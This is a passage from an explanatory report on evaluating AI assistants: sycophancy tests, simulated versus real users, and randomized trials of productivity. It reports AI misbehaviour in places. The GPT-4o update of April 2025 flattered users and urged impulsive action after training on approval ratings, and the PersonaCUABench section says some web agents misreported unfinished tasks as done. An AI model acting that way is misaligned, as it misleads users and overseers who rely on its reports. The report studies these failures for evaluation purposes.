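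X: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%

Y: 90%

Y leads by 6 points even though it leaves a wrong figure in a fifth of its notes. Collecting more ratings would make the department more confident in the wrong choice. With 100 ratings for each assistant, the 95% interval for Y's lead runs from about −3 to 15 points, so the department might hesitate. With 10,000 ratings for each, it runs from about 5 to 7 points.

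Evaluators can measure sycophancy directly by changing something that should not affect the answer. In one test, Naveed and Fain compared a model's feedback on a piece of work with its feedback on the same work when the user said they "really like" it. Among the pairs that differed, feedback was more positive after that remark 94.7% of the time for the default persona and 65.2% of the time even for the accurate persona. The default persona was already flattering people, which may explain why the sycophantic personas were no more popular than it was.

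Another test uses 1,591 pairs of stories, each pair describing the same quarrel from both sides. In 25% of the pairs, the default persona told both storytellers that they were not at fault. The strongly sycophantic persona did so in 63%. Tests like these suit work with no agreed standard, because an evaluator can see that the verdict depends on who is speaking, even without knowing which verdict is right.

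Where the right answer is known, the department should also guard against an assistant that contradicts everyone. It could write two versions of 40 questions from its files, one in which the analyst states the correct figure and one in which the analyst states a wrong one. The useful measure is

share of correct figures accepted − share of wrong figures accepted

An assistant that always agrees scores 100% − 100% = 0, and one that always disagrees also scores 0. Only an assistant that can tell when to agree and when to disagree scores well.

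### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and published two accounts of it. It released an update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering people and, worse, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

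OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline tests of the update generally looked good before release. The company had also run an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the developer compares their behaviour and ratings with those of other users. These users seemed to like the update, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers shown side by side, and their patterns of use.

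OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch. Some of them said this one felt "slightly off". They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly reported, although the company had discussed that risk for some time. None of its release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users liked it, despite the unease of a few experts, and later called this the wrong decision.

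Approval had probably shaped the model as well. During this kind of training, a developer scores the model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers to too much focus on short-term feedback.

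If that explanation is right, the A/B test was a poor check on the training. Both relied on users' immediate approval, so a model that had learned to flatter users would also do well in the test. The same problem would recur in a system that kept learning from approval after release. An independent check would have needed a different kind of evidence, such as the paired questions described above.

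It is less clear how much weight the testers' unease deserved. OpenAI published no figures and did not say how often its testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well. One correct hunch cannot show that hunches are reliable. But a hunch is quick to check. If an experienced analyst says the assistant's drafts feel too eager to please, the department can spend a day testing for that before it decides.

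OpenAI has since committed to testing for sycophancy before launch and to blocking a release over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight. The last change should help when users come to regret an answer they liked at first, but it will not help if they never find out that the answer was bad.

### Costs that come later or fall on others

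A user can judge ease and quality correctly and still give a misleading rating, because some harms appear only later. Kewenig and colleagues asked their participants three days later what they had written about. In the planning group, 65% could name the topic of the first brief, compared with 46% of the others, a difference that ratings given on the day could not have reflected. The finding is weak, since about half the participants did not return for the recall test, and naming a topic is an easy test of memory. The researchers also describe field studies in which AI help improved students' homework but worsened their results in exams they sat without it. They caution that it is too early to draw a general conclusion about AI and learning, because the studies vary widely and journals may favour striking results.

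An AI system can also harm people other than its user. Naveed and Fain cite research in which sycophantic advice about personal conflicts made people more certain they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. The other person in the conflict bears part of that harm but cannot rate the advice.

At work, an assistant's errors often take up the time of whoever receives the result. Suppose the assistant saves an analyst 20 minutes on each of 100 notes, or about 33 hours in total, but 12 more of the notes than before contain an error, and the minister's office spends three hours correcting each one. The corrections take 36 hours, so the government as a whole loses time. The analysts would truthfully report that the assistant saves them 20 minutes a note. Asking more of them, or asking more carefully, would not reveal the loss, so the department would have to ask the minister's office.

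### What users know that testers do not

User-friendliness is still necessary, because a system that people cannot or will not use has no value to them, however well it does in tests. MYCIN's developers never tried it on hospital wards, partly because it would have been so awkward to use there.

Suppose a planning version of the assistant improves a note by an average of 6 points, but analysts find it tiresome and use it for only 30% of their notes. A plainer version improves a note by 3 points, and they use it for 80%. Averaged over all notes, the gains are

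planning version: 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 points

plain version: 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points

The plain version is better unless the department can raise use of the version with the planning step above 40%. Kewenig and colleagues expect people to decline an optional tool that feels unhelpful. In their second task, 40% of participants pasted much of the task's wording into the assistant instead of working out what to ask, even though the best briefs could earn a bonus. Making the planning step compulsory would raise its use, but some analysts would click through it without thinking, and the 6-point difference might then shrink.

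Users also notice things that no tester thought to look for. Some participants in the Microsoft experiment wrote that they wanted to lock sentences they were happy with, or that specifying everything at the start took too long. These comments are more useful for improving the panel than a rating of its helpfulness. In the survey for *Beyond Benchmarks*, the two most common complaints were invented facts and content filtering. A rubric for briefing notes would probably cover invented facts but could easily miss content filtering, which would matter a great deal to a drug policy analyst if the assistant kept refusing to discuss drugs.

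In some uses, how people feel is a large part of the outcome. If a lonely person feels better after talking to an assistant, that is a benefit, and no outside expert can overrule it. But the person may be worse off later if the conversations replace visits from friends, so the feeling is only part of the value.

Satisfaction is therefore good evidence about what users can observe when they give the rating. It can show whether a system is pleasant or tiring, which of two versions is less frustrating, and where people get stuck. Together with perceived usefulness, it also gives some indication of whether people will keep using the system, although *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* found a correlation of only 0.63 between intention and actual use. Satisfaction is weak evidence about time saved, errors the user cannot detect, and anything that happens later or to someone else.

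Low ratings are usually more worth examining than high ones. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, while a thumbs-up may mean only that the reply was agreeable. Reviewers still need to read the replies that got a thumbs-down, since a user may have disliked one because it corrected their mistake.

The department can learn more by asking analysts what they observed, such as how many facts they had to correct, than by asking whether the draft was helpful. It can also ask once when the analyst signs the note and again after the minister's office has replied. If the second answers are much worse, the early ratings left something out, and the analysts can probably say what it was.

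## Do tests without real users predict what happens with them?

Because ratings miss so much, the department might prefer to test the assistant without users. It could run the assistant on last year's questions and grade the drafts against its rubric, or have a second language model play the analyst. Both tests are quick and cheap, but relying on them means assuming that real analysts would get about as much out of the assistant as the tests do. Several studies have checked that assumption by giving the same tasks to people.

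### An experiment with medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) report an experiment at the University of Oxford with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios that someone might face at home. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The doctors revised each scenario until they all agreed on the best course of action, chosen from a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

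Participants imagined that they were the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups had a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge, so it was a fair stand-in for the best alternative people have to a chat assistant. Each group supplied 600 answers.

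When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. Access to a model made people worse at this task, since the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs, which puts the control group's rate at no more than about 48%. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, which was not significantly different from the control group.

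All three models date from 2024, so these percentages are not estimates for current assistants, which may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether the people using them would. The participants were also acting. Someone really in pain might describe it more fully, or be too frightened to describe it well.

### Where the information was lost

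The conversations show how an answer the model could have given was left out of the person's final response. The table gives the share of cases in which a relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

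On average, the rate falls by about 26 percentage points from the first row to the second, and by at least 34 more from the second to the third. Even if every correct final answer had come from the model, people would have kept a relevant suggestion at most about half the time (0.345 / 0.686).

Part of the first loss came from what people told the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the person began by giving only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the model's likely replies. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

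The second loss came when people chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant relied on the model's tone, explaining that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

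The department's assistant could lose information in the same two places. A question in last year's files may come with a paragraph of background, while a busy analyst may type only "options on rent subsidy?" and leave the assistant to guess the rest. Even if the draft contains the one fact that matters to the minister, the analyst may cut it to keep the note to two pages. A test that gives the assistant the archived question and grades its draft would miss both problems.

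### Two cheaper tests that failed to predict the result

The Oxford researchers also checked whether the usual tests would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions, about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for a human candidate. But their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. In several cases a model scored more than 80% on the exam questions about a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right.

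The other test used simulated users. A simulated user is a language model instructed to play a person. The evaluator gives it a goal, the facts the person would know and sometimes a personality. It writes an opening message, the system under test replies, and a program passes messages back and forth until the simulated user ends the conversation or reaches a limit. The evaluator then checks the result, asks the simulated user to rate the service, or does both. Nobody has to recruit or pay participants, so a developer can rerun hundreds of conversations after every change to the system.

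Bean and colleagues ran 300 such conversations, ten for each combination of model and scenario. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, both well above the rates for real participants. The simulated results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the simulated patients chose the right course of action either every time or never.

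The test with simulated patients barely identified which scenarios were hard, which even an overly optimistic test can do. In scenarios where simulated patients' success rate in choosing a course of action was 10 points higher, real people's was only 2 to 3 points higher. The two groups' success rates in naming conditions were unrelated. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, and the researchers added this part of the study after preregistering the rest.

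### How simulated users differ from people

More detailed evidence comes from customer service. In the benchmark τ-bench, an agent helps a customer of an airline or online shop, for example by changing a booking. The agent has to follow the company's policies and can look up and edit its records. A simulated user normally plays the customer, and a program then checks whether the final records are correct.

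Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The people and the simulators all dealt with the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2. The table compares the people's messages with those of one simulator, GPT-4o.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
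|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to provide all their information at once. A simulated customer might open with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, where a real one would just ask for help with a return. When something went wrong, people complained, while simulators often politely suggested an alternative. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, and its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. The rate was lower with four models trained specially to imitate users, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to trouble following complex instructions rather than to realism.

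More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. In a small trial on 50 tasks, telling a simulator how people behave brought some of its habits closer to theirs but lowered its overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Comparing one group of people with another gave a score of 92.7.

Simulated users who are easy to help hide some weaknesses more than others, so the department can't rely on them to choose between assistants. It could if they raised every system's score by the same amount. Suppose one assistant asks for missing details and another guesses them. Suppose also that real analysts leave out something important in 60% of their requests, and the simulated analyst never does.

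| Assistant | Sound notes, complete request | Sound notes, incomplete request | Result with the simulator | Result with analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks | 80% | 70% | 80% | 74% |
| Guesses | 85% | 45% | 85% | 61% |

The simulator picks the assistant that guesses, which would be 13 points worse in use.

### Errors in both directions

Simulated users do not always make a system look better than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-4o agent on the shop tasks from τ-bench, both with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and with language models playing the customer. The agent completed 67.0% of the tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who changed the simulator between two versions of an agent could easily mistake that difference for an improvement in the agent.

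For the comparison with people, the researchers chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. The levels ran from tasks that the agent never completed in five attempts with a simulated user to tasks that it always completed. They measured the mismatch by

calibration error = Σ *w*ᵢ |*h*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|

where *h*ᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at level *i*, *s*ᵢ is its success rate with the simulated user, and *w*ᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. For participants in the United States, the error was 15.1 percentage points. On the hardest tasks the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people and never with the simulated user. On moderately difficult tasks it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people and 60% with the simulated user.

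Chance may partly explain the result for the hardest tasks. The researchers chose these tasks because the agent had failed them every time, but an agent that can complete a task 45% of the time will still fail it five times in a row about once in 20. Chance is a less likely explanation for the moderate tasks. The agent averaged about 68% over all the shop tasks, and if luck had affected which tasks were selected, their success rate would tend to move back towards that average when they were tested again.

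An average can hide such errors completely. The agent's success rate with the simulated user averaged 50% over the 18 tasks, by design. With speakers of Standard American English it averaged 50.6%, yet the calibration error for this group was 11.7 points. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, the success rate was 39.4% and the error was 20.3 points. The gap between the two dialects was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), although only 22 of them spoke African American Vernacular English. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

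The reasons for failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They judged the agent alone to be at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated users and 24.5% of those with people. Failures with people more often began when the customer misunderstood the task or did only part of it. A developer who relied on simulations would therefore spend time correcting the agent's mistakes and little time helping it handle confused customers.

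### Can evaluators check the simulator first?

Several research groups have built sets of measures for how realistic a simulated user is. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, November 2026) tested four of these sets by breaking a simulator in ten ways and checking whether its scores fell. In one version the simulated user approved broken work, in another it pursued a different goal, and in a third it excused one particular agent's faults.

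The SimulatorArena and SWE-Together sets each detected six of the ten faults, and the VISTA set detected five. The fourth set, based on the similarity score that Zhou, Sun and colleagues developed, detected none. All four missed the favouritism, even though it changed the agents' scores and ranking. Some combined scores rose when the simulated user accepted broken work.

Favouritism is probably hard to see because each conversation looks plausible when read alone. A slightly too pleased customer seems unusual only when someone compares their reactions to two agents. Simulators can also be too lenient without being told to be. In one unaltered example, a simulated user wanted a logo and a banner for a video channel. One agent delivered the image files and another only instructions for making them elsewhere, but the user called both results "perfect".

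Earlier research found that LLM judges tend to rate their own outputs higher, so a simulated analyst that runs on the same model as one of the candidate assistants might favour that assistant. This bias could determine which assistant the department buys. Repeating the test with simulators built on two or three other models would show whether the ranking depends on the simulator's model.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose their own measures, which detected all ten faults, but they also chose the faults, which makes the result less impressive. Their measures detected the favouritism by comparing the simulator's ranking of agents with one based on real users' reactions, which an evaluator has only after real users have tried the agents.

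They also compared six simulators on 351 real work sessions, using nine agents. The simulator that came closest to the real users' ranking had a Kendall's τ of 0.67. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs ranked in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Nine agents make 36 pairs, so 0.67 means 30 right and 6 wrong. The simulator with the most realistic overall behaviour scored only 0.44, or 26 right and 10 wrong. A simulator that behaves realistically evidently may not rank agents as users would, and an evaluator choosing an assistant needs one that does. The same language model classified the reactions of both real and simulated users, which may account for some of the agreement.

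Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then giving people a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area and reporting whether the simulators' ranking holds. The department could use a simulated analyst to reduce ten assistants to three, then have its own analysts try those three, typing their requests as they normally would. The simulated stage might still eliminate the assistant that works best with real people.

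### The same task from different people

Most simulated users have one style, although the people in an office have many. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined how much the style of a request affects agents that operate websites on someone's behalf. It used 74 tasks from existing benchmarks and 44 personas written for the study, including experts, older people, young adults and busy people with a deadline. A language model played each persona, putting the task into that person's words and answering the agent's questions. The agent never saw the original instruction.

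Nine models met an average of 68.9% of each task's requirements when given the original instructions, but 44.1% when given the personas' requests. This drop of 24.8 points is slightly larger than the gap between the best and worst models on the original instructions (76.8% and 54.8%). The models scored highest on requests from expert personas (50.4%) and lowest on those from older personas (40.2%). The ranking of the models also changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash was near the top on the original instructions but seventh on the older personas' requests.

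Missing information explains only part of the drop. In 59.9% of the cases that lost points, the agent acted on what the user had asked for but got some of it wrong. In 17.1%, it missed only requirements that the user had never mentioned. Forcing one model, GPT-6 Astra, to ask a question before starting did not help, and neither did showing it the persona's profile. Only 24% of the agents' questions in the main experiment were about a requirement that the user had left out.

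Another 11.2% of the losses were arguably not failures. In one task, an older user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent an offer to a freelancer. The agent stopped before sending it. The automatic check recorded a failure because the original task was to send the offer, but the user gave the agent 5 out of 5.

Even when an agent met every requirement of a persona's task, the user gave it the top rating only 62.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the original instructions. When agents failed at tasks such as ordering food or sending an email, users still believed the task was done in 56% of cases. That figure fell to 27% once they saw what had changed on the website. Agents had misreported the result in some of their final messages.

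However, no real users took part. The same language model wrote the requests and gave the ratings, and Li and colleagues warn that their personas may reflect stereotypes, so the figure for older personas is not an estimate for older people. With real users, the drop could be larger, because they may leave out even more than the personas did, or smaller, because the personas may exaggerate how differently people write. The experiment does show that rewording the same tasks can change a score as much as replacing the model. The department should therefore build its test from requests that analysts actually typed, without expanding abbreviations or filling in missing details.

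### When testing the system alone is enough

Leaving people out of a test sometimes does little harm because their part in the work is so small. This is most likely when someone hands over a whole job, the request contains everything the system needs, and anyone can check the result against a clear standard. For example, a company might ask an agent to calculate legal fees from a billing register under fixed rules. The correct total doesn't depend on how well the person and the agent converse. Gupta and Chandwani (2026), in *LH-Bench*, similarly argue that pass-or-fail scoring works for tasks with a single correct answer but not for long office jobs with subjective requirements.

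*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of such jobs, with over 1,000 computer-based tasks from 55 fields. More than 250 industry experts helped develop them. Besides the legal fees, the tasks include finding the fault in a payment system and laying out a circuit board. A program compares each result with a hidden reference, so the score does not depend on an LLM judge.

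In late November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard in *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* from Snorkel AI, a company that helps fund the benchmark. The model fully completed 45.9% of the 122 public tasks and averaged 77.4% with partial credit. Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 each completed 53 tasks (43.4%), compared with the leader's 56, so the order at the top could easily be due to chance. On the hardest tier of tasks, Sun and colleagues report an average completion rate below 1% across the commonly used combinations of models and agent software.

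Even a good test of this kind measures capability, and usefulness also depends on the cost of checking. Suppose a job takes a person *h* hours, the agent gets it right with probability *p*, and checking the result takes *c* hours. If the person redoes every failed job from scratch, handing it over saves time on average when

*c* + (1 − *p*)*h* < *h*, or *c* < *ph*

At a completion rate of 45.9%, a six-hour job is worth handing over only if checking the result takes less than about 2 hours 45 minutes. The limit is higher if the person can repair a failed attempt, which the high partial scores suggest is often possible. But the calculation assumes that the person catches every failure, and someone who hands over a real job usually doesn't have the correct answer that the benchmark's program uses for comparison.

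The department could reasonably test the assistant's document search this way. For a sample of questions in the analysts' own words, experienced staff could list the documents that a good note must use, and a program could count how many the assistant finds. The draft needs a test with analysts, because its value depends on what they ask for, which errors they notice and what they keep in the note that reaches the minister.

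## How can a trial measure the difference a system makes?

The most direct way to test the assistant with analysts is a randomized controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets it. If analysts chose for themselves, the comparison could mislead the department, because keen users may also be better writers or have easier subjects. With random assignment, the groups differ at the start only by luck, and those differences matter less as the groups grow. The trial estimates the assistant's uplift, meaning the causal effect, positive or negative, of access to an AI system on what people achieve.

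### Planning the department's trial

The department first has to decide which analysts the result should apply to. If every analyst will get the assistant, the participants should be a random sample of all analysts rather than volunteers, who may be unusually good at using AI. In the earlier invented example, new analysts gained from the assistant and specialists lost, so the department should also randomly assign the assistant within each group. Otherwise, most of the specialists and few of the new analysts could get the assistant by chance.

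The control group should work as analysts would if the department bought nothing. If the analysts already use a general chatbot, they should keep it. A trial that banned all AI in the control group would instead measure the benefit of having any AI at all, which is probably larger than the benefit of buying this system.

The department can randomly assign the assistant to notes, analysts or teams. If it randomizes notes, each analyst writes some with the assistant and some without, so differences in skill between analysts largely cancel out. But an analyst may start copying the structure of the assistant's drafts in notes written without it, which would hide part of its effect. Randomizing analysts avoids this problem unless colleagues share tips and drafts. If they do, the department would have to randomize whole teams.

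Before anyone writes a note, the department should record its main outcome and its method of analysis in a public registry. The main outcome might be the share of notes that are sound, and the second outcome might be the working time per note, including checking. Suppose the assistant has no effect and the department compares 20 unrelated outcomes. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, each outcome has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. A department that chose its main outcome after seeing the results could often report a benefit that does not exist.

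Analysts will know whether they have the assistant, but graders don't need to know which analysts had it. Graders should see the notes in one format and without names, as when the department wrote its rubric.

Some effects take longer to appear. A month later, the department could count the corrections that the minister's office had to make. After six months, it could ask both groups to write a note without the assistant, to find out whether regular users had lost some skill. The control group would have to go without the assistant until then, which is a drawback if the assistant is good.

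### How many people or notes

The size of a trial depends mainly on the smallest effect worth detecting. For two equal groups, the number of people in each is

*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*²

Here *d* is the effect divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. *z*₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, meaning that 5% of trials of a useless system would give a false alarm. *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*. An effect of 0.3 standard deviations needs 2 × 2.8² / 0.09, or about 175 people per group. An effect half that size would need four times as many people.

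*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI, because early studies set precedents and researchers can analyse their data in many ways. This raises the required sample size from 175 to 296. Testing whether two kinds of people respond differently takes about four times as many participants as testing the overall effect.

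For an outcome measured as a percentage, such as the share of sound notes, the formula becomes

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two percentages. In the invented example, the assistant raised the share of sound notes from 60% to 80% for new analysts, which the department could detect with 79 notes per group at the 5% level. For specialists, the rise was from 90% to 91%, which would take about 13,500 notes per group. No department could run that trial. But 150 specialist notes per group would estimate the difference to within about 7 points, which might be enough to rule out a benefit large enough to justify the licences.

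These numbers are right only if the notes are independent, and they aren't if the department randomizes analysts who each write several notes. The department then has to multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of notes per analyst and *ρ* is the correlation between notes by the same analyst. With ten notes per analyst and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8, so each group would need 490 notes instead of 175, which takes 49 analysts.

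### Five principles and some problems peculiar to AI

The guidelines take four principles from an established framework for experiments and a fifth from the open science movement. The last column gives examples of how they apply to the department.

| Principle | Question | A way the trial could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Does the outcome capture what matters? | Graders reward the assistant's polished prose |
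| Internal validity | Did access to the assistant cause the difference? | Control analysts borrow a colleague's account |
| External validity | For whom and for what work does the result hold? | Every note in the trial is about housing |
| Statistical conclusion validity | Do the numbers support the claim? | Each group has only twelve analysts |
| Transparency, repeatability and verification | Can outsiders check and repeat the work? | Nobody recorded the model version |

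Strength on one principle can't make up for weakness on another. If a large, well-run trial measured the wrong outcome, its results would be reliable but wouldn't tell the department what it wanted to know. The principles come from fields with long experience of trials, but nobody has yet tested whether following the 33 detailed guidelines improves research on AI.

A supplier may update an AI model halfway through a trial, whereas a drug stays the same. The department should ask for a fixed version. If the supplier refuses, both groups should work over the same weeks, and the department should log the date of every update. The result would then apply to a mixture of versions.

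Secret use by the control group is harder to prevent, because AI is easy to obtain. Suppose using the assistant raises the share of sound notes by 20 percentage points. Analysts use it for 80% of the notes in the assistant group and, secretly, for 30% in the control group. The measured difference is then (0.8 − 0.3) × 20 = 10 points, and detecting it takes about four times as many notes as detecting the full 20 points.

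The guidelines recommend tracking actual use through activity logs or screen recordings, but basing the main result on the groups as randomly assigned, which is called an intention-to-treat analysis. As a second analysis, the department could divide the 10 points by the difference in use, 0.5, to recover the 20 points. This is valid only if assignment affects the notes solely through use of the assistant, and if nobody uses it only when told not to.

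The undivided figure is often more relevant to a release decision. If a fifth of notes in the assistant group don't involve the assistant, a similar share probably won't after release. If analysts in the control group secretly used public chatbots that they would have used anyway, that use is part of the best alternative. But if they borrowed the assistant itself, their use happened only because of the trial, and it makes the assistant look less useful than it is.

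### METR's two experiments with programmers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) randomized tasks rather than people. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they mostly used a code editor called Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

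The measure of the effect was

*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Adjusted for task difficulty, *S* was +19%, so the developers took longer when they could use AI. The unadjusted figure was +34%, partly because the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder. The developers had forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and even afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a reduction of 39%, and experts in machine learning 38%.

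Screen recordings suggest that the extra time went into writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the results. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues think that the size of the projects and the developers' deep knowledge of them contributed to the slowdown, and they warn against applying the result to small, new or unfamiliar projects. Developers reported their own working times, but other measures gave similar results.

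METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first experiment, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced working time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones.

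However, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider these results unreliable. More developers refused to take part than before because they did not want to do half their work without AI. The pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. Of the developers METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Another completed none of the tasks that a coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. Some developers also worked on other things while their agents ran, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken.

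Randomization balances the tasks that enter a trial, but it cannot correct for tasks that never enter. Suppose the withheld tasks would have made up 30% of the work, and AI saves 4% of the time on the submitted tasks and 50% on the withheld ones. The overall saving is

0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 50% = 17.8%

Nobody knows how AI would have affected the time spent on the withheld tasks, so no analysis of the submitted tasks can settle the overall effect. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and found an overall time saving of 6%, which rose to 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour. A rough allowance for missing people and tasks raised the estimate to 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a large saving, so the 20% figure illustrates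 how much selection could matter and is not a corrected result.

### What METR has measured since

METR's newer trial, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. Participants all had the same task, to make a model-training program run faster, and eight hours of active working time. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

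This design suits a department that already has one assistant and is considering another, because the older system is the best alternative to the new one. Since everyone works with AI, nobody has a reason to withhold tasks or refuse to take part. But the study was a pilot that used one task with an easily measured result, and it does not estimate how much either model helps compared with no AI.

METR has also gathered evidence without a trial, by surveying 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. METR doubts that the gains are this large, partly because people in its first experiment had badly overestimated the time savings. Its own staff, who know that result well, reported the smallest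 increases in value.

For an assessment published in November 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, but it had no control group of Anthropic researchers working without AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

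### The outcome can decide the answer

People can work much faster without producing much more of value. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive display of some data. The display would have taken far longer by hand, but without AI the researcher might not have built it, because it wasn't very important.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured several outcomes for the same group of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier and compared how their output changed. The study was not a randomized trial. The table gives the combined effect of adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work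 alone.

| Outcome | Output after adoption, relative to output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

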